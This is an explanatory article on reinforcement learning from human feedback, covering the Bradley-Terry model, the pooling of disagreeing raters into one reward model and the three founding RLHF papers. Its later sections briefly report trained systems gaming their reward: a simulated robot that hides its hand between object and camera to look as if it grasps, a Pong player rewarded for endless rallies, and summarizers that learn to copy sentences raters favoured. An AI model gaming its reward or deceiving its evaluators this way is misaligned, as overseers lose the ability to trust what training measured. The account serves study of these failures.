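# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and the Assumption of a Single Reward Model

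## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers show people two or more outputs and ask which is better. The developers use the answers to build a second program, which predicts such choices by giving each output a numerical score. They then train the original system to produce outputs that score highly. The people who judge the outputs are mostly paid contractors, and papers call them raters, labelers or annotators.

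RLHF became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and announced that it had been trained with the method. RLHF is now one of several stages in training such systems. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it alongside a newer stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF is used for qualities that are not easily checked this way, including tone, style and length.

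### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat registers the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The rule that picks the action is the policy. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature fluctuates. The training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more probable, and after many rounds the policy settles into a sensible rule, such as turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

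More generally, a policy gives a probability for every action in every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Training doesn't test whether the reward is a good one. If the programmer had given the reward of 1 for any temperature above 68, the thermostat could have learned to run the heater all through July and still received the maximum reward.

### Language models before human feedback

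A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It can generate text of any length by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This step, called pre-training, produces a base model.

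A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

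Supervised fine-tuning is the first remedy. People write good answers to a sample of prompts (the inputs that users type), and developers continue next-token training on these demonstrations. The model learns to answer prompts. But each demonstration supplies only one answer to imitate, token by token. It doesn't show which of two decent answers is better or what to avoid, and someone has to be able to write it.

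The terms from the thermostat example also apply to language models. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the model is the policy, which gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x) for an input x. The standard set-up is simpler than the thermostat because each episode is one prompt and one answer, with no new state afterwards, but it still needs a reward.

### Goals that nobody can write down

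The reward for a thermostat can be written in one line of code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts with tasks that have no such simple reward, such as teaching a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which one. A rough approximation is risky because training will maximise it whether or not the table gets clean.

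A program can also learn from demonstrations, either by copying an expert's behaviour or by inferring what the expert was trying to achieve. This fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, as with a robot that has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. However, people can often still recognise a good result. Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward for backflips, but they taught a simulated robot to do them using less than an hour of human choices between short video clips.

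Much of what people want from a language model is like this. Lambert prints two short poems about a hopeful goldfish and asks which is better. No formula settles it, but most readers will have a view, even if they could not have written either poem. Lambert counts among the main reasons the method works that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

People could in principle watch everything the system does and reward it themselves, but this is impractical because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted a reward function to a limited number of human judgments and used it to compute the rewards. Their raters judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

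### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Asking raters which of two outputs is better avoids the need for a scoring scale. If raters mark each output out of ten instead, one person may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues say they collected comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently.

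Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned the 100 people in each task either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted the numerical answers into comparisons so that they could mark both versions the same way. Direct comparison was faster and gave fewer errors in all seven tasks. The difference in error rates ranged from large (17% against 46% for distances between cities) to slight (29% against 31% for advertising taglines, where there was no right answer and "error" meant disagreement between people).

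This seems odd at first, because two scores contain all the information in a comparison and more. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare items by privately scoring each one and checking which score is higher. They also point out that a comparison yields only one bit of information, so comparing is better overall only when its errors are rare enough.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts, five for each of three genres, judge 150 Chinese paintings both by marking them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Agreement between the experts, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the marks. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such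 as artistic conception. Differences in how people use a scale therefore explain some of the apparent differences in taste, but not all of them, since the experts still ranked the paintings differently when they only had to compare.

Comparisons can also work better than scores even when the rater is perfectly consistent. Christiano and colleagues tested a simulated rater that could report the true reward exactly. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward function to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the exact totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari video games, neither method was consistently better.

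A comparison records which output won but not by how much. Zhao and colleagues needed the marks to put their rankings on a meaningful scale. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can systematically find the model people would most prefer. Suppose developers can either fix a factual error in the answer to one prompt or improve the style of the answer to another. To choose well, they need to know how much each improvement matters, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not reveal that.

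Some comparisons are also hard to make. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that choosing between two summaries often means weighing different kinds of fault against each other, and two careful people can weigh them differently. Comparisons are still the usual practice. Lambert notes that some developers have let raters mark how strongly they prefer an output on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a win or loss before training.

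### The pipeline in three steps

In one prompt from Lambert's book, a user asks how to sleep better. One possible answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a quiet, dark room. Another is a formatted plan with headings, tips for tonight and daily habits.

1. Developers collect comparisons. The model produces several outputs for each of many prompts, and raters choose between them. Suppose a rater picks the one-sentence answer. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is one comparison.
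2. Developers fit a reward model. This is a second neural network, usually built from a copy of the language model, that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until its scores predict the raters' choices: the further one output's score lies above another's, the more probable the predicted win, according to a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model can then score outputs that no rater has seen.
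3. Developers train the policy against the reward model. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for straying far from the reference model, the copy of the policy from before this step, guards against outputs that score well without being good.

Ouyang and colleagues also list three steps, but they divide the work differently. Their first step is supervised fine-tuning, and their second is both collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model. Developers can also repeat the steps, having raters judge the improved policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to the larger set of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time.

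Raters take no part in the last step, so their choices affect the policy only through the score. If the one-sentence answer scores 1.2 and the plan scores 0.4, training pushes the policy towards the short answer for anyone who sends that prompt, regardless of why the rater chose it.

### The three founding papers

Learning from people's rankings is older than RLHF in its present form, and Christiano and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the same basic approach. Three papers, all co-written by Paul Christiano, developed it into the current method. Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to text, training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarise. Ouyang and colleagues applied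 it to the larger GPT-3 across the wide range of instructions OpenAI's customers were sending, and named the result InstructGPT. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

Ziegler and colleagues posted their paper in September 2019 and revised it in January 2020, so some works cite it as 2019 and others as 2020.

### One score for everybody

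Christiano and colleagues describe their method as if there were one "human overseer" whose preferences the system should satisfy, but several contractors could supply the choices for a single training run. Where the contractors' choices worked less well than those of a simulated rater, they suggest human error and inconsistency between contractors as possible causes. In the GPT-2 experiments, raters strongly preferred summaries copied from the article to reference summaries written by people, while OpenAI reports that the researchers thought the reference summaries were better. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues write that nobody can train one system to suit everyone's preferences at once.

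All three papers nevertheless pooled the choices and fitted a reward model that receives no information about who made them or who will use the system. This is called a single, or monolithic, reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives the usual justification, which is that RLHF turns noisy preference data into an underlying utility function that assigns each output a number for how much a person values it. The word "noisy" suggests that each output has one true value and that raters deviate from it by mistake. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement between raters as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

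Suppose two raters disagree about the answers about sleep. If one of them misread the plan, adding raters will correct the mistake. But if one wants a sentence and the other wants a plan, neither is mistaken, and the reward model still returns one number for each answer. It is then unclear what that number measures or whose preferences a policy trained on it serves.

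## From a choice between two outputs to a score

The Bradley-Terry model, the formula that connects a reward model's scores to raters' choices, is much older than RLHF. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

### The Bradley-Terry model

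Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side applies the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, to the gap r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If the one-sentence answer about sleep scores 1.2 and the plan scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the one-sentence answer is 69%.

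Odds are easier to work with here than probabilities. The odds of A over B equal exp(r(A) − r(B)), so each extra point of score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds also multiply across comparisons, so if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce an argument from 1955 that this condition alone is enough to derive the whole model. A developer who adopts the formula therefore assumes that the condition holds even for pairs no rater has compared.

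### Deriving the formula from random utility

The usual derivation starts from a random utility model, in which people pick whichever option seems best at the time, but how good an option seems can vary. Suppose outputs A and B have fixed utilities r(A) and r(B). The rater perceives them as r(A) + ε(A) and r(B) + ε(B), where ε(A) and ε(B) are random errors, and picks the output with the larger sum. The errors might come from tiredness, or from whichever sentence caught the rater's eye.

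The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the two errors are independent and both come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)). We write a for exp(r(A)) and b for exp(r(B)).

1. The probability that the perceived value of B falls below t is exp(−b·exp(−t)).
2. The probability density of the perceived value of A at t is a·exp(−t)·exp(−a·exp(−t)).
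3. A wins if its perceived value is t and B's is lower. The errors are independent, so the two expressions multiply, and integrating over every possible t gives

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ a·exp(−t)·exp(−(a + b)·exp(−t)) dt = a / (a + b).

Substituting z = exp(−t) turns the integral into that of a·exp(−(a + b)z) from zero to infinity, which equals a / (a + b). Dividing the top and bottom by a gives the logistic formula.

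The Gumbel distribution is used partly for convenience. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), a survey of such models in economics, lists computational advantages among the distribution's attractions. There is also a psychological argument, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1967 paper. If a sensation is the largest of many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards the Gumbel for most ordinary kinds of stimulus, whereas if it is their average, its distribution tends towards the Gaussian, or bell curve.

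Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, had used the Gaussian in 1927. In the simplest version of his model, the errors are independent with the same standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring A is Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has no closed form. Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry usually give similar probabilities and differ mainly in the tails. If both give 70% for some gap between r(A) and r(B), then for a gap three times as large, Bradley-Terry gives 92.7% and Thurstone's model gives 94.2%. At six times the original gap, the weaker output wins about 6 times in 1,000 under Bradley-Terry and less than once in 1,000 under Thurstone's model.

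### Fitting the scores

Developers have the choices and want the scores, so they use the formula in reverse. Take a comparison in which one output won and another lost. The loss for that comparison is

−ln P(winner preferred to loser),

where P comes from the current scores. If the model gave the rater's actual choice a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. If it gave that choice 10%, the loss is 2.3. Added up over all the comparisons, this is the cross-entropy loss, which Christiano and colleagues minimised to fit their reward function.

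Minimising the loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the choices are independent given the scores, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximisation into minimisation.

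Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons. If p is the predicted probability that A wins, the total loss is −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p). With equal scores, p is 0.5 and the loss is 6.93. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the loss rises to 7.27, because p is then 0.88 and B's three wins are unlikely. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is 10p − 7, which is zero when p = 0.7. The fitted gap is therefore ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and the loss there is 6.11.

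Ten comparisons leave the gap between two outputs' scores very uncertain. If output A wins seven of them, the fitted gap is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 2.2. If A wins 700 of 1,000, the fitted gap is the same, but the interval narrows to between 0.71 and 0.98. If A wins all ten, there is no best gap, since a larger one always fits better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty for large scores, which guarantees a single solution.

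When developers train a reward model, each comparison raises the score of the output the rater chose and lowers the score of the other. Both changes are proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had given to the rater's choice, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one. The change is the same size whether the rater misclicked or firmly holds a minority view.

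### Only differences count

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, r(A) − r(B). Adding 100 to both changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the comparisons exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to an average of zero.

The constant can differ between prompts. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't compare an answer about sleep with one about tax. Adding 5 to every score for the sleep prompt and subtracting 5 from every score for the tax prompt would therefore leave the loss unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that, in general, comparisons fix the scores of a set of items, up to one constant, only if they link all the items together. A neural network will still produce scores for both prompts, but the difference between a sleep score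 and a tax score depends on how the network generalises from one kind of text to another.

The units are also a convention, because the derivation above gave the Gumbel errors a standard size. If the errors and the utility gaps were both twice as large, raters would make each choice with the same probability. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes the case where noise varies between prompts and finds that choices reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise. A score gap of 0.85 could therefore reflect a trivial difference that raters judge reliably or an important one that they judge unreliably.

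### Two ways to get 70%

In the derivation, the 70% comes from inconsistency within each rater. A rater mildly prefers A but, because of random errors, picks B three times in ten. If every rater is like this, A wins 70% of the pooled comparisons.

Suppose instead that 70% of raters always pick the one-sentence answer, 30% always pick the plan, and none of them makes a mistake. The one-sentence answer again wins 70% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted gap is again 0.85.

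| | Every rater wavers | The population is divided |
|---|---|---|
| What a rater does | Picks A 70% of the time | Always picks A (70% of raters) or always picks B (30%) |
| Share of pooled choices for A | 70% | 70% |
| Fitted score gap | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance that two different raters disagree | 42% | 42% |
| Chance that one rater, asked twice, gives two different answers | 42% | 0% |

McFadden pointed out in 1976 that a single person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally the same as an experimenter who draws a new person for each choice, each with a fixed utility function. Economists found this appealing because it let them keep the assumption that individuals are consistent. The equivalence is a problem for a reward model because averaging corrects for one person's inconsistency, but in a divided population it produces a score that describes none of the members.

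Collecting more anonymous choices doesn't help, since it only measures the 70% more precisely. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model, including a rater's identity and momentary errors. The pooled probability is an average over all the hidden context.

The last row of the table separates the two cases, but filling it in requires asking the same rater about the same pair again and recording that it was the same rater. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the gap between the last two rows measures how persistent the disagreement is. They score each choice as +1 for A and −1 for B and take each person's average over many hypothetical repetitions. The variance of these averages across people is exactly twice the gap. With wavering raters, everyone's average is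 0.4, so the variance is zero. In the divided population, each person's average is either +1 or −1, and the variance is 0.84, twice the gap of 0.42. Real raters could lie anywhere between these two cases.

Saravanan and colleagues add a case that the table leaves out, in which 40% of raters prefer A and the other 60% have no preference but must choose, so they pick at random. A then gets 40% plus half of 60%, which is again 70%. Detecting this case requires a "no preference" button. In simulations with 512 anonymous choices for each pair, a rule given only those choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out the disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information. Only a rule given both repeated choices and "no preference" answers could reliably identify all three situations.

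Repeating questions also has a weakness, because the proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent draws from the same tendencies. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to look consistent, which would make an uncertain rater appear to have a firm preference. A stable difference between raters also does not necessarily reflect a difference in values, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge. Two raters may always disagree because one of them understood the instructions differently.

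### From one mind to a crowd

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts with a single observer who compares the same pair many times and does not always give the same answer. Thurstone then extends the law to a group in which each person judges each pair once. This extension treats the variation between people like the variation within one person. Thurstone thought that was probably safe for judging the weight of a cylinder but "not so certain" for handwriting or English composition. Even there, the assumption would do for practical purposes, provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen. A population in which some people want a sentence and others want a formatted plan is split in this way.

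The caution soon disappeared. Thurstone's own 1931 paper, *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, describes presenting two specimens "to a subject repeatedly or once to a group of subjects" as though the two methods were interchangeable.

The other sources of the model are also about individuals, or not about opinions at all. Zermelo was modelling chess players rather than tastes. Duncan Luce's 1959 book was called *Individual Choice Behavior*. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) notes that both Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, whose choice rule Christiano and colleagues cite alongside Bradley-Terry, were modelling one person at a time. The model has a sound basis as a theory of one person, because people do choose differently when offered the same options again. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) write that experimenters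 almost always treat individual choice as probabilistic.

The terms of the formula change meaning when developers apply it to a group of people. The error ε(A) now includes differences between people's tastes as well as momentary lapses. More data will not average out these differences, because they are properties of the people themselves. The score r(A) now summarizes a population instead of measuring what an output is worth to one person. It equals the population's average utility (up to the usual constant and choice of units) only if tastes vary in the way that the Gumbel derivation requires.

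A group's choices may not follow Bradley-Terry even when each rater's do. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each rater separate utilities and separate Gumbel errors, so that every individual follows Bradley-Terry exactly, and then averages their probabilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that such an average does not in general follow any Bradley-Terry model. For example, if half the raters score three outputs A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half pick at random, then over the whole group A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. For a single set of scores to fit both percentages, A would have to beat C 83% of the time. It actually does so 74% of the time, because the half picking at random stays at 50% however far apart the outputs are.

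A poor fit of this kind can suggest that the raters differ, but it doesn't prove it, because identical raters who don't follow the Bradley-Terry model could produce the same percentages.

The formula can also be justified without any theory of the mind. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to derive it, several of them purely statistical. For example, Bradley-Terry is the model with the greatest entropy (roughly, the fewest added assumptions) among those that reproduce each item's actual number of wins. To estimate the strengths of a fixed set of items, the model needs only their win totals and how often each pair was compared. On this view, the formula is a reasonable way to compress a table of results, whoever produced them. But a score that only compresses win totals does not estimate how much anybody values an output, so the claim that RLHF recovers an underlying utility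 function needs the psychological interpretation.

### What the model rules out

A model that gives each output one score cannot represent cyclic preferences. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, even if raters favour C over A. Three raters can produce a cycle even when each is perfectly consistent. Suppose one ranks the outputs A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

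A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model can also produce a cycle over three choices by chance, but the model requires both directions of the cycle to be equally probable. Here the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27, while the reverse cycle has probability 1/27. Each output wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted scores are all equal and the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the raters had tossed coins.

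One person can have cyclic preferences too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. If the three raters in the example above were instead brevity, accuracy and warmth, someone who picked whichever output was better on more of them would have the same cyclic preferences. Some researchers have responded by dropping the score and treating training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the output that people prefer.

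Luce's version of the model, which covers choices among any number of options, also excludes any effect of the other options on the odds between two of them. McFadden discusses an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960, using a pony and a bicycle. Suppose people divide evenly between the two, and the seller then adds a second bicycle in a different colour. Under Luce's rule, each of the three gets a third of the choices. But the people who wanted a pony presumably still want one, so the pony should keep its half and the bicycles should share the rest. The example violates the assumption that the errors are independent, because someone who likes one bicycle unusually well will probably like the other one too.

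This matters even when raters only ever see two outputs at a time. Suppose half the raters want the one-sentence answer about sleep and half want the plan. Someone then corrects a typo in the plan, and 99% of raters prefer the corrected version. Because the original plan ties with the one-sentence answer, Bradley-Terry implies that the corrected plan would beat the one-sentence answer 99% of the time. But it would still win only about half the time, because hardly anyone who wants one sentence will change their mind over a typo.

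Fitting the scores to equal numbers of all three comparisons produces a compromise in which the corrected plan has a 68% chance of being preferred to the one-sentence answer, and the one-sentence answer has a 68% chance of being preferred to the original plan. If raters had never seen the original plan, the fitted scores of the corrected plan and the one-sentence answer would have been equal.

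## How the three founding papers trained their reward models

All three founding papers fitted their reward models to raters' choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, or Luce's version of it for more than two options. They differed in what they showed raters, how they handled ties and mistakes, and when they collected the choices. The systems they trained are far behind current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later developers adopted much of the design.

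### Video clips of robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues worked with eight simulated robotics tasks, such as getting a hopping robot to move to the right, and seven Atari games. Each had a reward that a program could compute. The researchers hid this reward from the system, even blacking out the score on the Atari screen, and used it only to measure how well training had worked.

Raters saw two video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose either clip, call it a tie or click "can't tell", and they usually took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers told them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and spelled out what counted as better. For the hopping robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height decided near-ties. Before judging Atari clips, raters had to play the game for five minutes. The researchers had fixed the goal in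 advance, which left little room for differences in taste.

The reward function scored each step of behaviour, and a clip's score was the sum of its steps' scores. Suppose a robot earns 0.10 per step in one 25-step clip and 0.06 per step in another. The totals are 2.5 and 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. The rater never says which step made the difference, so this has to be learned from many comparisons of different clips. The researchers also tried comparing single frames in the robotics tasks, but would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

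A tie counted as half a win for each clip. This trains the model to give both clips the same total reward, because the loss −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P) is lowest when P is 0.5. The researchers discarded any pair that a rater marked "can't tell".

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make occasional errors however obvious the choice is. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the predicted probability becomes 0.05 plus 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability, which keeps it between 5% and 95%. Suppose one clip's total is 10 points higher and the rater picks the other clip. Under the plain formula the loss is about 10, and this choice changes the scores about as much as any single choice can. With the adjustment the loss is about 3, and the choice hardly changes the scores.

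This protects the reward function against raters' slips, but it also discounts choices they meant to make. If 30% of choices go to clip B, the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to 0.96, because the formula attributes some of B's wins to chance. If B gets 5% of the choices or fewer, the formula can attribute all of them to chance. The best-fitting gap is then as large as if nobody had chosen B, so the scores would not reflect a preference held by one rater in twenty.

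The reward function averaged the scores of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The zero and units of each network's scores are arbitrary, so the researchers put the scores on the same scale before averaging them.

The researchers also used the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to show raters. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each network to predict the winner of each pair, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Varied predictions indicate that the comparisons so far leave the scores uncertain, not that raters disagree with one another. The researchers called the method crude, and on some tasks it worked less well than picking pairs at random.

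With 700 human comparisons, the system nearly matched training on the true reward in the robotics tasks. The researchers also tested a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons were usually between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task. People did better than the simulated rater with the Ant robot, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. That instruction helped more than the true reward's bonus for staying upright. These results come from one run per task with human raters, and one of the researchers supplied the choices for two of the eight tasks.

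With 5,500 human comparisons, the system made substantial progress on most of the Atari games but often did worse than a system trained on the true score. It did better on Enduro, a driving game in which a beginner hardly ever overtakes another car by accident. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the system had feedback to learn from before it could overtake. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes the Enduro results as superhuman, but reports that the method did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout. Christiano and colleagues suggest that very short clips of Qbert may have confused the raters.

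The method was ultimately meant to teach behaviour for which no reward existed. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. The researchers used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to stay level with other cars. They made the comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly what behaviour they were looking for. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflipping robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, which worked but produced less elegant flips.

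OpenAI also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look to raters as if it were grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

### Why raters had to keep answering during training

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. On Pong, a game like table tennis, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

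Early clips show only what an untrained policy does. A Pong player that moves its paddle at random presumably misses the ball often and rarely scores, so comparisons between its clips mostly show that missing is bad. The reward fitted to those comparisons captures little else about the game. An endless rally is close to ideal under such a reward because the player never misses.

Later comparisons could have corrected this. A rater who saw a clip of a rally next to a clip of the policy scoring a point would have picked the second, and the reward function would have changed. But raters had stopped comparing the policy's clips by the time it could play rallies.

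The rater in this test was simulated and made no mistakes, so human error cannot explain the failure. The reward function gave the wrong rewards for behaviour that did not yet exist when the researchers collected the comparisons. In the main robotics runs, only a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and they gathered the rest during training, at a gradually falling rate.

### Choosing among four continuations

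The text experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Raters read a short excerpt from a book and picked the best of four possible continuations, each about a sentence long. The best continuation was the most "positive and happy" in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Showing four continuations at once let raters judge more options for each excerpt they read.

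The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, which produced one score instead of probabilities for the next token. To fit it, the researchers used Luce's rule, also known as a softmax:

P(continuation b is chosen) = exp(r(b)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4))).

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If one continuation scores 1 and the other three score 0, the first has a 48% chance of being the rater's choice. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the actual choice, or 0.74 if the rater picks the first continuation. The paper omits the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because minimising the printed loss would lower the score of whichever continuation the rater chose, and the trained models moved in the direction the raters wanted.

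Luce's rule also brings back the problem of the pony and the two bicycles, because raters who like two nearly identical continuations split their choices between them.

For these style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Raters preferred the trained model to the untuned one for 88% of excerpts in the happy task and 86% in the descriptive task. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model continued with a routine question to the officer. In one of the trained model's continuations, the constable smiled, "obviously pleased to see them".

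The researchers also trained a model on the scores of a classifier that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices for 77% of excerpts, so the classifier was evidently a poor guide to whether a scene in a novel was happy.

Scale AI supplied both the raters who made the training comparisons and those who judged the finished models. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this kind of test can show that training fitted the raters' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers care about. For the summaries, the raters' judgments differed widely from what the researchers cared about.

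### How copying entered the reward

For summaries, the researchers used up to 60,000 comparisons each for news articles and Reddit posts. Raters chose the trained model's summaries over human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues call the resulting models "smart copiers" because they copied selectively. On Reddit, 28% of summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey", or another filler word.

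OpenAI reported how much each version of GPT-2 copied and how often its summaries were accurate. The researchers checked accuracy themselves, on 30 texts of each kind.

| Version of GPT-2 | Sentences copied, news | Sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 8% | 4% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 16% | 3% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
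| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 30% | 6% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 98% | 71% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

A sentence copied from the article is usually true, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences that did not belong together. Raters had instructions to penalise invented information but none about copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, and raters tended to choose its copied summaries because they were accurate.

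Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because raters rarely chose the human-written summaries, which the researchers also considered accurate. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary 60% of the time on news and 55% on Reddit.

OpenAI attributes this copying to a shortcut by raters. Checking a summary written in new words means comparing each claim with the article, but a rater can quickly see that a sentence was lifted from it. A rater in a hurry could therefore pick whichever summary copied. The reward model was given only the choice and not the reason for it, so copying raised the score whether the rater was being careful or saving time. Training the policy for a high score then turned occasional copying into nearly constant copying.

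More raters would not have solved this if they had used the same shortcut, because averaging only removes errors that point in different directions, and these all favoured copying. The reward model may have predicted the raters' choices well and still have been a poor measure of summary quality.

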